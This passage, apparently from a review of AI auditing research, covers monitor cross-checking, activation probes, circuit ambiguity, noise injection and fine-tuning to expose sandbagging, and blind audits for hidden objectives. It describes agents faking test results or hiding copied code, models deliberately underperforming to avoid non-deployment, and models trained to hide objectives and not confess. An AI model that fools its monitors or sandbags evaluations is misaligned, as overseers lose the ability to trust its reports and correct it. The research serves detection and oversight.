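The tests and the reviewer sort the four cases into the same two groups. Adding the log lets the company tell all four apart. The company has three monitors but only two independent readings, just as a set of three equations can have rank two.

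The reviewer becomes useful if the agent can control the test results. Mahran proves that an agent in control of one monitor can hide only the differences that every other monitor misses. If the agent writes faulty code and fakes a passing test result, the reviewer still finds that the code fails, and no row of the table combines a passing test with a failing review. Without the reviewer, the false result would go undetected. No other monitor detects copied code, so an agent that controlled the log could pass off copied code as its own.

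This protection works only if the company compares the monitors with each other and the monitors that the agent doesn't control keep giving true readings. Somebody who reads only the tests will miss the contradiction. If the reviewer copies the test results into a report, the agent effectively controls both the results and the report. Asking the agent to explain what it did would add a column to the table, but the agent would also control what that column contains.

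Mahran treats monitors as exact, but real ones make mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, 5% of honest runs will look contradictory, so a contradiction justifies investigation but doesn't prove tampering. A second monitor that draws the same distinctions can also help by averaging out random errors, unless both make the same ones. Mahran cites Yang and colleagues, who report that repeated verdicts from one AI judge add little when their errors are correlated, and Goel and colleagues, who report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

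### Reading activations with a probe

Srivastava also analyses the case of an auditor who uses a sample of real tasks instead of random tests, with a probe that reads the model's activations to detect whether each task contains a trigger for misbehaviour. The number of samples the auditor needs depends on the probe's accuracy, regardless of how rare the trigger is in tests.

Let α₁ be the share of trigger tasks that the probe flags and α₀ the share of other tasks that it correctly leaves alone. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. If the probe flags a share q of real tasks, the share that contain the trigger is

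p = (q − (1 − α₀))/γ.

For a probe with α₁ = 80% and α₀ = 90%, γ is 0.7. If it flags 17% of real tasks, p is (0.17 − 0.10)/0.7, or 10%. About 1,500 tasks are enough to estimate p to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If γ were 0.1, the auditor would need about 74,000 tasks for the same precision. At γ = 0, the probe flags the same share of tasks whatever p is, so the auditor cannot estimate p from that share.

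Srivastava also gives a sample size for estimating the harm the model does in use, to within ε_R and with a probability of error of at most η:

m ≥ (18/(γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η).

This comes to about 81,000 tasks for the same probe, margin and confidence, but the proof contains a mistake in the step that corrects the measured harm for tasks the probe misclassifies. If the model always does harm on trigger tasks and never does otherwise, the corrected figure for trigger tasks should be 1, but with the numbers above it is 0.60. The formula for p doesn't rely on this step, so an auditor who already knows how much harm the model does with and without the trigger can still use p to estimate the total.

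The auditor also has to know the probe's error rates in real use. If the probe correctly leaves only 85% of ordinary tasks unflagged and the auditor believes it leaves 90%, the estimate of p rises from 10% to 16%. Worse, if the probe reads the wrong feature and flags 10% of all tasks, with or without the trigger, the auditor would estimate that p is zero. More samples would make the auditor more confident in these wrong answers. To measure the error rates, the auditor needs examples whose hidden state is already known. The rates may still change on unfamiliar tasks, as they did when Hopkins and colleagues tested lie detectors on new kinds of lie.

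A probe can more easily show that a model distinguishes two inputs than that it doesn't. If the probe's readings differ, the model must represent the inputs differently, but matching readings may only mean that the probe ignores the difference. For instance, a probe that adds two activations gives 4 for both (1, 3) and (2, 2). Mahran shows that a null result proves a distinction is absent only when the probe loses no information from the representation it reads, and even then only for that representation.

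### Several explanations for one network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm a network uses and the parts of the network that carry it out. An auditor who knew this could predict how the network would behave in untested situations. But more than one explanation may fit the same network.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this with different intermediate steps, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could list every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs. Of these, 85 reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on their own, and they had an average of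 535.8 valid interpretations each as a sequence of logical operations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. In each case, changing the network's internal state had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one interpretation. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, which may behave differently. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained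 3,209 valid circuits.

Multiple explanations are harmless if they all lead to the same answer to the auditor's question. Every valid circuit in the tiny network gives the same output when both inputs are 1. But the circuits use different neurons, so an auditor who wanted to remove a behaviour by disabling one neuron could choose a different neuron depending on which circuit they consulted. Méloux and colleagues suggest judging explanations by their usefulness for a stated purpose, or requiring them to pass several kinds of test.

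*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines the test that the second search relied on. In this test, researchers choose a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then copy part of the network's internal state from its run on one input into its run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be as complicated as the researchers like, any algorithm fits any network that performs the task. The proof requires fairly mild assumptions, such as that every layer preserves all the information about the input.

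Their experiments show how misleading this can be. In one task, a sentence says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and the model has to answer "Juana". The researchers tested language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They still found flexible maps under which an algorithm that solves the task matched the models with 100% accuracy, because the maps supplied the structure that the researchers were looking for in the models.

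Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a trained model that could do the task. Requiring the map to be linear therefore makes the test informative again, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. An auditor can run the same analysis on a network with random weights as a control. If the explanation fits that network too, its fit to the trained one is weak evidence. Checking the map on new inputs also helps, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map fitted to one set of examples will work on others.

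### Changing the model

An auditor can also alter a model's weights and see how its behaviour changes. Mahran's result that nobody can detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model applies only to tests that leave the model unchanged.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to models' weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but if the model is deliberately underperforming, the noise may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the skill, raising the score. They compared each model's original score with its best score at about a hundred noise levels, using five random draws.

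When models were instructed to underperform, noise raised the score significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest effect was on school science questions, where the best noisy copy of Phi-3-medium scored 10.3 times as high as the original. When the same model was not underperforming, noise raised its score by only 3%. The method also worked on two models trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

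In another test, Mistral Large received instructions to do its best, then a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and two noisy copies solved all of them. This is the most realistic case because nobody had told the model to underperform, but it is only one case.

The rise in score was sometimes similar for honest and underperforming models. Picking the best of hundreds of noisy copies can raise an honest model's score by luck, in one case by 14%, while the smallest rise for a model told to underperform was 18%. Even so, a simple classifier that used only the size of the rise was right 96.2% of the time on models it hadn't seen.

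The method relies on concealment being more fragile than skill. If a model can answer 90% of questions but pretends to manage only 30%, and the noise needed to stop the pretence also cuts its real ability to 30%, the auditor will see no rise in its score. Tice and colleagues warn that this may happen on harder benchmarks, and Mahran predicts smaller rises on tasks that need more layers of processing. Mahran also points out an untested implication, which is that if noise removes concealment, the noisy model should give the same individual answers as a noisy copy that was never underperforming, not just get the same score.

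Fine-tuning is a more direct way to bring out a hidden skill. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that their colleagues had trained to underperform unless given a password. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant evaluation restored full performance in all of them. Training on examples from other evaluations didn't work, nor did training the models not to refuse requests.

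The same training sometimes improved honest models, so a rise in the score doesn't prove concealment. This ambiguity matters to an auditor who wants to know whether the model was hiding something, but less to one deciding which safeguards the model needs, because the higher score shows what the model can do after training on one example, whatever caused the rise.

This method works only if someone can supply a correct answer, which may be impossible for tasks beyond human ability, and if the model responds normally to training. Taylor and colleagues caution that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

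### Training data and outside records

A log that the model can't write to is the clearest example of an independent channel in Mahran's sense. For instance, the security alert that one model set off at UK AISI didn't depend on the model's account of events. Such records contain only what somebody set them up to capture. A network log can show that an agent made a connection, but not why it did so or what it would have done on another task.

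Training data can help an auditor judge a model's motives, since it shows what the developer rewarded or described to the model, but it doesn't determine what the model learned. Two models can fit the same examples and behave differently elsewhere, like the two reporters in the vault. An auditor should also ask who produced the data, because another AI model may have written part of it.

Both kinds of record may be outside the model's control but within the developer's. An auditor who trusts the developer can use them as they are. An auditor who doesn't would need to compare them with something the developer can't edit, such as bills and usage records from an outside company that supplied the computing power.

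### What blind audits have found

In a blind audit, researchers give a model a hidden property and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an early audit of this kind, in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. This suggests that access helped, but the successful teams had both sources and only one team had neither, so the result can't show which source mattered or how much.

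Taylor and colleagues made the auditors' job harder by including honest models designed to look suspicious. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one evaluation unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of similar size had to identify the underperforming models, and could compare all five with a weaker model it knew to be honest.

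The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperforming model and accusing all three honest ones. The underperforming models were harder to detect when the red team had trained them to copy the outputs of a real weaker model, as the theory of imitation predicts. Probes correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model across many evaluations, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them, and the team found it hard to decide which readings to trust.

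The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single example exposed the underperforming model the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed. The honest models were also unusually misleading, so ordinary honest models would probably cause fewer false alarms.

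In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the auditor to compare methods on a much larger scale. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

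| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion | about 35% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

In raw text completion, the model continues text outside the usual chat format. This method helped only when a second model wrote a wide range of prompts for it. Two other black-box methods with the same kind of help reached 53.2% and 51.6%, higher than every method that used the models' internals.

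Results varied with how the models were trained. For models that learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, access to internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and the best black-box method reached 86.6%. For models that learned from conversations, access to internals made almost no difference. Good results in an audit of deliberately altered models may therefore depend on how the models were altered.

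An auditor can always ignore extra access, so the lower success rates in some cases suggest that the investigator used the evidence poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes neglected a tool, failed to tell useful readings from noise, or saw relevant evidence without drawing the right conclusion. A more capable investigator might rank the tools differently.

AuditBench also leaves out the blue team's main difficulty. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the investigator couldn't wrongly flag a model that had none, and it could make ten guesses.

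The benefit of wider access seems to depend on what the auditor is looking for. Many of the behaviours in AuditBench appeared in the models' ordinary answers, so the auditor mainly had to find a prompt that revealed them, and generating more varied prompts helped. A model that imitates a weaker one may leave no such clue in its answers. For those models, changing the weights helped most in the auditing game.

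### The cost and security of wider access

Giving auditors more access takes staff time and computing power. The blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models and still misjudged three. Using noise to test one model for underperformance, as Tice and colleagues did, takes about 500 runs of the benchmark.

Auditors can limit how much internal access they need by requesting it only for the tasks where it helps most. Goyal and colleagues found that it helps much more with some tasks than with others. AuditBench suggests a relatively easy improvement: letting auditors control the raw text that the model continues. An ordinary chat interface doesn't allow this, but the developer can provide it without releasing the weights.

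Security is harder to resolve. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Each additional person or computer with access increases the risk of theft. Some audit methods also create hazards. To bring out a dangerous skill by fine-tuning, auditors need correct examples of that skill, and they end up with a copy of the model that uses it readily.

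Supporters of wider access reply that auditors can work with the weights without taking them away. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) discusses technical, physical and legal safeguards for this. Auditors might, for example, send their analyses through a restricted interface or work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. Noise injection suits such an arrangement because the auditor must be allowed to change the weights but doesn't need to see them. Developers could also offer fine-tuning through an interface and delete the altered copy afterwards.

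These safeguards leave the developer in charge of the equipment, so an auditor has to trust that the developer ran the right analysis on the right model. The auditor can partly check this by comparing channels. If the developer supplies activations from the final layer, the auditor can work out which words they predict and compare these with the public version's answers to the same prompts. This would expose a crude substitution, but not one where the two models differ only on prompts the auditor didn't try.
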